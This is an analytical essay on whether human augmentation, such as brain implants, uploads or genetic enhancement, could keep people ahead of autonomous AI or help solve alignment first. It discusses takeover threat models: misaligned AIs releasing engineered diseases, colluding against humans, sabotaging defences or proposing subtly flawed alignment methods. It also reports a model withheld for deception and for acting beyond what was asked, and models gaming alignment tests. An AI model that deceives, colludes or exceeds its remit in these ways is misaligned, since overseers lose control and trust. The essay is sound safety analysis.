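Aguirre and the treaty's drafters both assume that ordinary people can enforce a ban. If that is true, a ban can work without augmentation. If it is false, augmentation has to arrive before autonomous AI becomes too dangerous, and no one can enforce the ban in the meantime.

In an intermediate case, ordinary people can maintain a ban on autonomous AI for some years, and augmented people can maintain it for longer. Suppose the ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year and augmentation takes 15 years to arrive. The ban has about a 46% chance of lasting that long. If augmented officials then reduce the yearly risk to 1%, its chance of lasting 30 years is about 40%, compared with 21% if nobody is augmented. This benefit is large, but most of the danger comes in the first 15 years. If ordinary officials could reduce the yearly risk in that period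 to 2%, the chance of the ban lasting 30 years would rise from 40% to about 64%.

Augmentation could help earlier if politicians lack the will to act because they don't understand the danger. Scher and colleagues think world leaders would act if they understood it. Newton found a wide gap between laboratory leaders, who warned of a possible catastrophe as soon as next year, and the government, which was unconvinced. More intelligent politicians might at least follow the argument, but the laboratory leaders already follow it and are still building AI. Scher and colleagues explain this as a coordination problem, since understanding the danger does not give any one laboratory leader the power to stop the others.

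### Whether augmented people would agree

Augmented people might settle some factual disputes faster than people do now. If two governments disagree about whether an AI system can escape its controls, augmented scientists could design a test that convinces both. Conflicting interests are harder to reconcile, because two augmented negotiators can agree on every fact about superintelligence and still each want their own country to own it.

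Some writers therefore propose improving people's motives as well as their intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss moral enhancement, a proposal by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu to use technology to make people less destructive. Combined with cognitive enhancement, it might encourage the cooperation needed to manage dangerous technologies. But the leaders who most need better motives may be the least willing to accept it. A country whose leaders became more trusting would also be easier to exploit, so each country would want the others to go first.

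An implant that let leaders prove their sincerity could remove a good deal of distrust. But it would have to work on people with strong reasons to tamper with it, and a president who sincerely promises to obey a treaty cannot bind the next president.

Augmentation could also create new disagreements. The engineer Kevin Warwick suggested that people joined to machines might develop "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones, and different kinds of augmentation could lead people to different values. Mark Gubrud argued that increased automation could make countries more self-reliant and so make cooperation harder. A country full of highly capable merged workers might likewise need less from other countries. If most merged people relied on the same few AI models, they might agree more easily, but the companies that trained those models would influence what they agreed on.

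## Whether augmented humans could stay ahead of autonomous AI

Another reply to the objection is that even if governments fail to stop people from building autonomous AI, merged humans might be able to outcompete it, or contain it if it became dangerous. There would be many of them, and together they would hold most of the world's money, computers and weapons. This would not require a treaty, but merged humans would have to gain a large lead before powerful autonomous AI arrives and keep that lead afterward.

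### Many powers in balance

In 2017, Musk explained the idea to Urban by comparing it to Superman. He said superpowers are harmless if everybody comes from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious problem. Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI partly for this reason. OpenAI would publish its discoveries, so that when one group built superintelligence, thousands of others would be close behind. Implants would then tie these systems to the wishes of many people. Wait But Why adds that people who think with AI can also defend themselves with it, and that humanity is less likely to lose control of AI systems whose goals vary widely. OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed, so the plan to publish its discoveries has lapsed.

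The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy calls his version "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. He set it out in a February 2024 interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He expected superintelligence within three to ten years. He thought a general slowdown would fail because a single defector could dominate everyone else, and he liked the idea of millions or billions of AI systems keeping one another in check. But he notes in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that giving AI to everyone does not prevent AI from overtaking people. He concluded that human minds need hardware that can compete with AI, and that at least millions of people need it.

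McConaghy described two ways to get there. Neuralink's way starts with surgery, so the company has to solve the engineering, satisfy regulators, and only then persuade healthy people to want an implant. The alternative is to start with products that need no surgery, such as glasses that let people send messages silently or search a recording of everything they have seen. He expects that once millions of people depend on these products, they will demand faster connections, and eventually implants. His host, Jim Rutt, had owned Google's smart glasses and found no use for them. Rutt thought a new device would have to be about five times as good as a phone, and McConaghy agreed that it would need an advantage of about that size.

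McConaghy's slides, like Kurzweil's path, end with a person who runs on silicon alone. De Garis saw little point in merging because the hybrid would be almost all machine, but McConaghy considers the result still the same person, just as a bicycle becomes part of its rider.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, came to favor merging humans with AI partly because he doubted that separate AI systems could balance one another. His 2023 essay drew on the Ethereum community's efforts to prevent any one program from running most of the network. The largest program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked together to reduce it. Buterin thought self-improving AI systems would be harder to balance, because the strongest might pull ahead quickly and people would be too weak to intervene. He also expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually,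 unless a world government could stop every small group with a few graphics chips from doing so. He wanted merging to start with better tools, then move to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps mind uploading.

Others would leave the policing to AI itself. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the writer J. Storrs Hall expects a great variety of AGIs, with the moral ones keeping the unsafe ones in check. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted AGIs of similar ability to police one another, so that people would not have to guard something much more intelligent than themselves. But whether an AI system improves too fast to be stopped depends on who is watching it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a more sophisticated AGI might overcome even a network a hundred times as intelligent as a network of people. The AGIs doing the policing might also unite against humans.

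Merged humans could police autonomous AI themselves, and their human halves would have a stake in the result. But this depends on their using a variety of AI models. If a billion merged people all rely on the same five models, they provide closer to five independent checks than a billion.

### Copying an unaligned AI's strategies

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined what it would take for people to keep their share of influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 contenders have the same prospects, so people should on average end up with 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

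The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. People do not yet know what they will want in the long run, so this influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it.

The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

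The proof shows that the first player need not lose, but it doesn't show how to play. People facing an unaligned AI might have the same difficulty. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they could give an AI system a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence for them and keep them in control of it, and the AI would work out the details. Merged humans might also understand more of the strategies themselves, but they would have to trust the AI half's judgment on any strategy their human half couldn't understand.

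Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail, and merging would not remove the most important one, which is that people may lack AI that is as capable as the unaligned AI and works for them. If the only safe systems they can build are weaker, they cannot copy what the unaligned AI does. Attaching an AI to a brain does not align the AI. If the AI halves of merged humans are unaligned, the 99% share in Taylor's argument may not belong to humans.

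People are also physically fragile. An AI system could release a disease or poison the air and keep running, while a merged human with a living body would die. Uploads would be less vulnerable because they could keep backups. A rival can also try to persuade people to want different things. Greater intelligence might help them notice manipulation, but an implant would give the rival a more direct way to manipulate them.

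Merged humans would be foolish to use some of the strategies they could copy from an autonomous AI. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of giving its user control of the world and a 50% chance of making the Earth uninhabitable. For an AI with 1% of the world's resources, taking the gamble raises its expected share from 1% to 50%. For merged humans with the other 99%, taking it lowers their expected share to 50%. An AI that does not need a habitable planet also loses less if the gamble fails, so it can demand concessions by threatening to take it. Taylor's argument applies to contests in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and this contest is different because both sides can lose.

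Musk wanted billions of merged people with different aims because they would restrain one another, making a human tyrant less likely. But copies of one AI system may all pursue the same goal, and merged people would have to act together to oppose them. This is a particular problem for Musk's version because people's different aims would slow their response.

Finally, people may not try to keep their share. They spend resources on living well now, and Christiano worried that they might hand some to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An AI that cares only about the distant future wouldn't divert resources in these ways. Christiano first suggested that this would give it only a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai answered that even that could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

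### How long a lead lasts

If autonomous AI grows faster than the merged, even a very large lead eventually disappears. Let the merged start with R times the AI's resources. They grow at a rate g per year, and the AI grows at g + d. After t years, the merged have Re^(−dt) times as much as the AI, so the AI catches up when this ratio reaches 1:

t = ln(R)/d.

A share of 99% means R is 99. If d is 0.3, the lead shrinks by about a quarter each year, and the AI catches up after about 15 years. If d is 1, it catches up in under five years.

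| Merged humans' share at the start | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 years | 7 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 46 years | 15 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 99.9% | 69 years | 23 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |

Because of the logarithm, a larger lead helps surprisingly little. Starting with ten times as many resources adds about 7.7 years if d is 0.3, and only 2.3 years if d is 1. Reducing d helps much more. An implant that doubles people's resources once and then stops improving adds about eight months when d is 1. Implants that keep improving, and so reduce d from 1 to 0.5, add 4.6 years.

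The human bottleneck, the cost of safety precautions, or ordinary spending could each make the AI grow faster than merged humans. Suppose both sides earn 50% a year on what they own, and the AI reinvests all of it while merged humans spend 60% of their earnings on themselves. Merged humans then grow at 20% a year, so d, the difference in growth rates, is 0.3. Even if they were as quick and clever as the AI, their share of the world could fall from 99% to half in about 15 years.

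The formula assumes that merged humans don't use their lead to hold the AI back. They could shut it down, buy up the chips it needs or refuse to trade with it. This is the best argument for the reply, because 15 years is a long time to act against a much weaker opponent. But they have to recognize the danger while they are still ahead. If an autonomous system earns money for its owners and obeys the law, they may see no reason to act until it is too strong.

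Augmented humans would also have to contain every dangerous AI system. If they had a 99% chance of containing each one, their chance of containing 100 in a row would be only about 37%.

### If attack is easier than defence

The AI may not have to catch up before it can win. Suppose one unit of resources spent on attack can defeat k units spent on defence. The AI is then a mortal danger once the merged have only k times as much as it does, which happens after

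t = ln(R/k)/d.

With R at 99, a tenfold advantage for the attacker (k = 10) cuts the time merged humans have from 15 years to about 7.6 when d is 0.3, and from 4.6 years to 2.3 when d is 1. If k is 99 or more, their lead gives no protection even at the start. If the defender has the tenfold advantage instead (k = 0.1), they have 23 years when d is 0.3 and nearly seven when d is 1.

In later work, Buterin tried to make k smaller. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticized a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then kills them with a chemical trigger. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories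 by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Buterin uses disease to show how the effects of separate defences multiply. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects up to about 18 others when nobody is immune, so the three defences would reduce the average to about one, the level at which an outbreak stops growing. An engineered disease could spread more easily than measles, and the calculation assumes that everyone has all three protections. But Buterin argues that defences don't have to provide complete safety, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

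He is similarly optimistic about computer security. If AI that finds software bugs is available to everyone, developers can find the bugs before they release a program, and attackers will have few left to exploit. People would also have their own AI to help them resist manipulation, and it would be only slightly less intelligent than the one trying to persuade them. These defences require local security forces that the hostile AI does not control, computers it cannot disable at once, and a public that has not already come to trust it.

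Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that preparation could defeat any particular attack but doubted that anyone would be able to prepare. If the leading AI systems are all misaligned, people will be relying on those same systems to build the defences. The systems could fund many impressive projects and quietly neglect those that would stop them. Abram Demski added in the discussion that even thousands of AI companies might provide little variety, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

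The two sides also disagree about how large a lead is decisive. Kokotajlo thought that aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the front, but he expected that making AI safe would set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson answered that new infrastructure takes years to build, so six months should not matter much. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI improves. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.8 times as capable if capability doubles every seven months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three months.

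Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that defenders might not use the time they had, because defences often arrive late even when they are technically easy. For example, chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk people out of them.

Commenters also disagreed about what several misaligned AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might instead side with humanity in exchange for most of the future's resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that unaugmented people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. Augmentation could help here, since people who understood the AI well enough to check its promises would be much harder to cheat. Most of Buterin's other defences, such as air filters,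 would work equally well for people without implants.

### Brain implants in 2026

Nobody has yet merged with an AI in the way that staying ahead of autonomous AI would require. Neuralink reported 12 recipients of its implant in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. They have paralysis or similar conditions and use the implant to move a cursor, type, play games and in some cases control a robotic arm. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, reached about 8 bits per second in the company's cursor test, while Neuralink's own staff typically managed about 10 with a mouse. The implant greatly helps someone who cannot use a mouse, but this level of control would not give a healthy person any new ability.

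Matt Angle's company, Paradromics, got permission in late 2025 to begin a trial of an implant for people who cannot speak. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, Angle writes that arguably only two companies, including his, are seriously pursuing fully implantable interfaces with high data rates. He estimates that human thought and behavior produce 10 to 50 bits per second, so his case for faster implants relies more on the richness of the senses and control of the body than on faster thinking.

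Some companies hope to avoid opening the skull. Merge Labs, which started with about $250 million, plans to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable device, already built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that a participant used to move four blocks with a robotic arm. An AI system inferred what the participant intended and helped complete the task. Better AI can therefore make a weak brain signal much more useful, but the AI then does more of the work.

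Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk planned to increase production of Neuralink's implants in 2026 so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on such AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink was aiming for 20,000 operations a year by 2031. At that rate, it would take 50 years to reach a million people.

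Growth could be faster. If the number of recipients doubled every six months from January 2026, slightly more slowly than it had just been growing, it would pass a million in late 2033 and a billion in late 2038. This projection is very generous for brain surgery on healthy people. It also leaves out what the implants can do, which today is to let people move a cursor by thinking.

A comment on *We have to Upgrade* argues that even much better implants may not raise adult intelligence very far. Much of the variation in people's abilities comes from the early development of the brain, which an implant cannot repeat. The comment expects genetic methods to take decades to have an effect. Brain emulation requires research on how the brain works, and that research might help somebody build AGI before anyone completes an upload.

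These figures also raise a difficulty with R. The calculation began with merged humans controlling 99% of the world's resources, but today they control none. Unaugmented people and their companies have the lead. If they have aligned AI, they can use Christiano's strategy without merging, and if they don't, giving some of them implants will not make up for the lack of aligned AI.

### How fast AI is moving

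The evaluation organization METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Buterin noted in July 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months. METR reported in a January 2026 update that it had doubled about every four months since 2023.

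At that time the best models could do tasks of about five hours. A career is about 80,000 working hours, which is about 14 doublings longer. If the length of task AI can do doubled every seven months, it would reach 80,000 hours in 2034, which agrees with Buterin's estimate of the mid-2030s. If it doubled every four months, it would reach that length in 2030. Neither date is a reliable forecast, because nobody has tested AI on tasks that long and the trend could speed up or slow down.

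Merged humans might hope to contribute judgment about which tasks are worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this kind of judgment in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems, while the same separate coding agent ran all the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The trend covers less than a year, and choosing experiments is only part of running a research program, but people might have expected to keep that part for longer than programming.

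At these rates, the catch-up formula gives merged humans only a few years. If an AI's influence grew as fast as METR's task length, doubling every seven months, d would be about 1.2 and a 99-fold lead would last less than four years. With a doubling every four months, d would be about 2.1 and the lead would last just over two years. But influence also depends on money, factories and trust, which grow more slowly than test scores. Merged humans would also use the same AI models, so d should count only the progress they cannot share in. If they kept up with nine tenths of the growth at the seven-month rate, d would be about 0.12 and their lead would last 39 years. The dispute is therefore less about how fast AI improves than about how much of that improvement merged humans can share in.

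### If AI progress is slower

McConaghy said in 2024 that the interfaces were losing the race with AI. Slower AI progress would give them more time, and forecasts of that progress still differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

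Some of the older arguments for slow progress are weaker now. Buterin reported the view that language models only match patterns, and that original thought may need methods nobody knows how to start developing. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Google DeepMind provides better evidence for Erdil's view that progress will be slow, since AI wrote most of the company's code in October without noticeably speeding up its progress. Davidson pointed out that defences take time to build, and the same is true of the power stations and factories that an autonomous AI would also need.

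Full automation in 2040 would leave about 14 years. That is enough for several generations of implants, though a child born in 2028 with engineered genes would be only 12 by then. A 2040 date would also leave more time to build the defences Buterin recommends, and he says his arguments get stronger as forecast timelines get longer.

Even so, the reply works only if augmented humans get ahead early and in large numbers. Under the generous projection, a million people, about 0.01% of humanity, would have implants by late 2033. They would need to control an enormous share of the world's wealth and computing power to outweigh autonomous AI, and everyone else would then face the lone Superman that Musk wanted to avoid. The billion merged people he imagined would not exist until late 2038, barely before Erdil's date and eight years after Patel's.

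## Whether augmented humans could solve alignment first

If augmented humans could learn how to build autonomous AI safely, they would not have to govern it or keep pace with it for long. That might take a few thousand exceptional researchers instead of a billion merged people, and they could publish the method for everyone to use. This reply to the objection addresses the alignment problem directly, and some of its firmest supporters think alignment is extremely hard.

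### Halting AI while people become more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the world should halt the development of advanced AI and use the time to augment human intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, has written in detail about the case for and against augmentation. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, he writes that Yudkowsky mainly hopes others will delay AGI and very intelligent people will then solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen also wants AGI research to stop and to be stigmatized like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

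The plan calls for a very large increase in intelligence. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that safe AGI probably requires solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the decades available. Its goal is to have many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion is that far above average, so there is about a 1% chance that such a person is alive today. The distribution is a rough guide at such extremes, but the goal is clearly well beyond the most gifted people in history.

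Most of these writers do not want to reach that goal by linking people to AI. *New cause area* recommends reprogenetics, which lets parents make genetic choices for their future children, as the method most likely to work. Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred uploads because software is easier to change than living tissue. They pointed out that researchers could record all of an upload's relevant brain activity and alter any part of the brain instantly, without surgery.

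Merging also fits badly with a government halt on AI development, because merged humans would get much of their ability from an AI that had stopped improving. Genetic methods could go ahead during the halt. And a merged researcher who used an AI system to judge whether AI was safe would be relying on a system whose own safety was in doubt. If this reply succeeds, it is therefore a better argument for augmentation than for merging.

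### An uploaded research team

Uploading could give researchers more time as well as more ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that if uploads came before AGI, somebody could upload a research team and run it much faster than the rest of humanity. If the team was among the first uploads, it might have enough subjective time to develop AGI without sacrificing safety for speed.

An uploaded team running 1,000 times as fast as ordinary people would experience 500 years during a six-month lead, but its experiments on ordinary computers would run no faster. If waiting for experiments made up 10% of the original research time, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or about 9.9, so the team would complete only about five years of research in the six months. Uploading a team therefore helps much more if alignment mainly requires thinking than if researchers have to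 train large models and see what they do.

Uploads could also provide information about human values. An AGI might work out an upload's goals directly from its brain, while the upload corrected the AGI's mistakes. But everyone else would have to trust the team and the security of its computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that someone who seized an upload's hardware could replace it with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker, perhaps without anybody noticing.

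### How far alignment is from solved

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that researchers still have much to do. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe, unknown misalignment throughout its models' behavior was very unlikely, but it also listed ways the company could be wrong. The models might have hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed, and their behavior might change suddenly as they became larger.

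In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a fuller inspection might have found better evidence.

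Limited abilities protect people only until the models improve. METR also examined the danger that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

OpenAI found a more concrete problem in September and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception, and that the model was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI could evidently detect some kinds of misalignment and was prepared to cancel a release because of them, but its training had still produced a deceptive model. It released a later model,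 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Researchers also lack a good way to tell whether they are making progress. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

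Laboratories could ask AI to solve alignment instead of waiting for augmented people. AI has been very successful in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check that an alignment method will work on a system more intelligent than its designers. A misaligned AI might propose a method with a flaw that suited its own goals. Augmented people could therefore be valuable as judges of proposed methods, even if AI supplied most of the ideas.

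### Whether alignment research would gain more

Augmented researchers could also make AI more capable. Suppose alignment needs 60 years of research at the current pace and dangerous autonomous AI needs 15. If augmentation makes both kinds of research five times as fast from the start, alignment takes 12 years and dangerous AI takes three, so dangerous AI still comes first. Alignment would come first only if augmentation sped up alignment research more than four times as much as capabilities research.

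Benson-Tilsen gives some reasons to expect augmented intelligence to help alignment more than it helps capabilities research. Building an AI that reliably helps people takes more understanding than building one that causes havoc, so alignment needs more new ideas. Alignment may also allow fewer mistakes, because a team that builds a powerful misaligned AGI may not get another chance, while a team that wants only to build AGI can try again when a system fails to work. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment depends especially on theory and foresight, which greater intelligence should improve.

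Alignment might also benefit more from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research could use many who are merely very bright. If augmentation raised everyone's ability by one standard deviation, about seven times as many people would be above today's two-standard-deviation mark, but about 43 times as many would be above today's four-standard-deviation mark. This would favor alignment, provided enough of the most able people chose to work on it.

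In a second post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why augmentation might increase the risk. He does not endorse all of them as stated, but he takes some seriously. One is that adding people helps alignment research less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas at once, quickly see which ones work and combine the successes. Alignment researchers often cannot study the most important problems until AGI exists. Their advances tend to rule out possible solutions, much as computer scientists have proved that whole classes of methods cannot settle the P versus NP problem, and a newcomer has to understand most of these limits before doing useful work.

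Alignment may also require patience, humility and sound judgment, which do not necessarily increase with IQ. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to that of a three-year-old gaining an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Someone who became better at solving puzzles without gaining better judgment might pursue an attractive idea that didn't help with alignment.

More intelligent AI developers might recognize the danger and stop. Benson-Tilsen thinks the rest would also find it harder to continue if many people who clearly understood AI better told them to stop. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI. An IQ seven standard deviations above the mean is far beyond 145, so the comparison does not settle the question, but it does suggest that intelligence alone will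 not make people work on alignment.

Benson-Tilsen's simplest argument is that making people less intelligent would probably not make the world safer. It would be a surprising coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it probably reduces the risk. But he later pointed out that institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden increase in intelligence could cause conflict and weaken governments' control over dangerous research, even if a more intelligent society would be safer in the long run.

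### Who gets the augmentation

Augmentation would help most if only committed alignment researchers received it. An uploaded team might come close to this, because whoever ran the project could choose its members. Genetic augmentation would be much harder to restrict. Benson-Tilsen assumes everyone could use it, because selecting people for good intentions would be largely unworkable and morally fraught.

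Under open access, many augmented people would presumably follow the same incentives as other talented people. AI companies could offer them high salaries, prestige and interesting technical problems. Parents willing to try a controversial technology might also be unusually willing to take risks with other technologies, and might encourage the same attitude in their children. If augmented people split between alignment and capabilities as researchers do now, augmentation would enlarge both fields without changing the balance between them.

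Benson-Tilsen uses "Red" for research that applies proven ideas in very large training runs, and "Blue" for more speculative research into new ideas. Augmented people would directly speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas, while Red research depends mainly on money and computing power. But their discoveries could attract investment and so speed up Red research as well.

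### What a halt changes

A complete halt on capabilities research would let alignment catch up. Suppose alignment needs 60 years of research at the current pace, and augmented researchers who work five times as fast arrive after 25 years. Ordinary researchers would have done 25 years of the work by then, and the augmented researchers would finish the remaining 35 in seven. The halt would have to last 32 years instead of 60. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, augmentation would raise its chance of lasting long enough from 30% to 52%.

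The benefit is smaller if some capabilities research continues in secret. Suppose this research proceeds at a tenth of its normal pace and augmentation also makes it five times as fast. It would make 2.5 years' worth of normal progress in the first 25 years and 3.5 years' worth in the next seven, for a total of six. Without augmentation, it would make the same progress over the 60 years needed to solve alignment. In this example, augmentation shortens the period during which the halt could collapse, but it does not reduce how far secret projects get before alignment is solved.

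Augmentation might help those projects even more than it helped alignment. A halt would mostly stop Red research, which needs large data centers that are hard to hide. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and discussion among specialists, so it is the most likely to continue during a halt, and it is also the kind that augmented people would speed up most.

The halt would also have to last long enough for augmentation to arrive. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that strong genetic augmentation might be technically possible within five to ten years, with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, but the children would then have to grow up. Without a halt or much slower AI progress, they would probably be too late to solve alignment first.

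### The danger of partly successful brain research

Research towards uploads could increase the danger before it produces one. To copy a whole human brain, scientists would first have to learn to copy parts of it or some of its methods of learning. AI companies might use those discoveries to build more capable systems that lacked human values. A research program that nearly succeeded could do more harm than one that achieved nothing, even though a complete and accurate upload might be very helpful.

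Scientists may be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole system performed well. But good performance would not prove that those parts worked as they do in a human brain. The system might behave like a particular person for half a minute, then gradually diverge as it learned differently from that person. That would remove much of the reason for trusting an upload, which is that it keeps the values of the person it came from.

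Whether an augmentation program reduces risk overall can depend on its chance of complete success. Suppose a successful program reduces the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points and an unsuccessful one increases it by 5. With a 10% chance of success, the expected reduction is 4 points and the expected increase is 4.5, so the program does slightly more harm than good. With a 20% chance, the expected reduction is 8 points and the expected increase is 4, so the program lowers the risk by 4 points on average.

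The harm would be smaller if AI companies had little use for the discoveries. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought research on uploading might not speed up AGI very much, and AI has since made enormous progress without copying the brain in detail. Mapping the brain's connections might also be safer than working out how it learns. A project could try to keep its partial results from AI companies, but it would have to do so for years while working on a problem that might need many outside experts.

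### Builders who do not use the method

Even a complete solution to alignment would protect people only from AI whose builders used it. The method therefore has to work and be attractive enough that every capable builder adopts it, unless something else stops those who refuse.

Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make a system aligned, which can include money, time and performance. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a system that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its owners would lose $30 billion in that catastrophe. Their expected loss is $300 million, so a purely self-interested company would pay at most 3% of its expected earnings to remove the danger. If the catastrophe would cost the whole world $100 trillion, the world's expected loss is $1 trillion, and removing the danger would be worthwhile even if it cost all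 of the company's expected earnings.

The size of the tax therefore affects how many builders use the method. Suppose there are 50 projects, and the most performance each will give up for safety is spread evenly between zero and 20%. Each project that skips the method has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the method works perfectly for the rest.

| Performance lost | Projects that skip the method | Total risk |
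|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1 | 2% |
| 2% | 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 25 | 40% |
| 20% | 50 | 64% |

Cutting the method's overhead from 10% to 2% reduces the risk as much as persuading 20 more projects to use it at 10%. Augmented researchers could therefore do a great deal of good by reducing the overhead of a method someone else discovered.

Money may be the easiest obstacle to deal with. Governments could pay once to develop the method and then give away the software. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested something similar for AI confinement, which restricts a system's access to the outside world. Cheap, ready-made software would make precautions more likely in a project that created AGI unexpectedly, but they warned that it might also give researchers a false sense of security.

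Delay is a bigger problem when builders are racing. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, then after a builder spends eight months applying a method to its system, the newest rival systems can complete tasks four times as long. A builder might accept a small, one-time delay, but it would stay behind if it had to repeat that delay with every new model.

Weaker performance would be especially hard to accept in war or finance. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that restricting an AGI makes it less useful to its makers, which makes it less likely that everyone will adopt the restrictions. If alignment required a person to approve every important action, the alignment tax would include all the performance lost to the human bottleneck.

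Some alignment methods might pay for themselves by making products more valuable, since customers want AI systems that follow instructions and don't deceive them. But this only gives companies a reason to fix problems customers notice, and a system could serve its customers well while harming everyone else. Even a free method would not prevent harm from a builder who applied it badly or wanted to use AI to attack people.

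Solving alignment could also lead more groups to try to build superintelligence. Once somebody knew how to build it safely, governments would find it harder to defend a halt, and projects that had waited might start, including some that would not use the safe method. The discoverers could build an aligned AI powerful enough to stop unsafe projects, but everyone would then depend on whoever controlled that AI.
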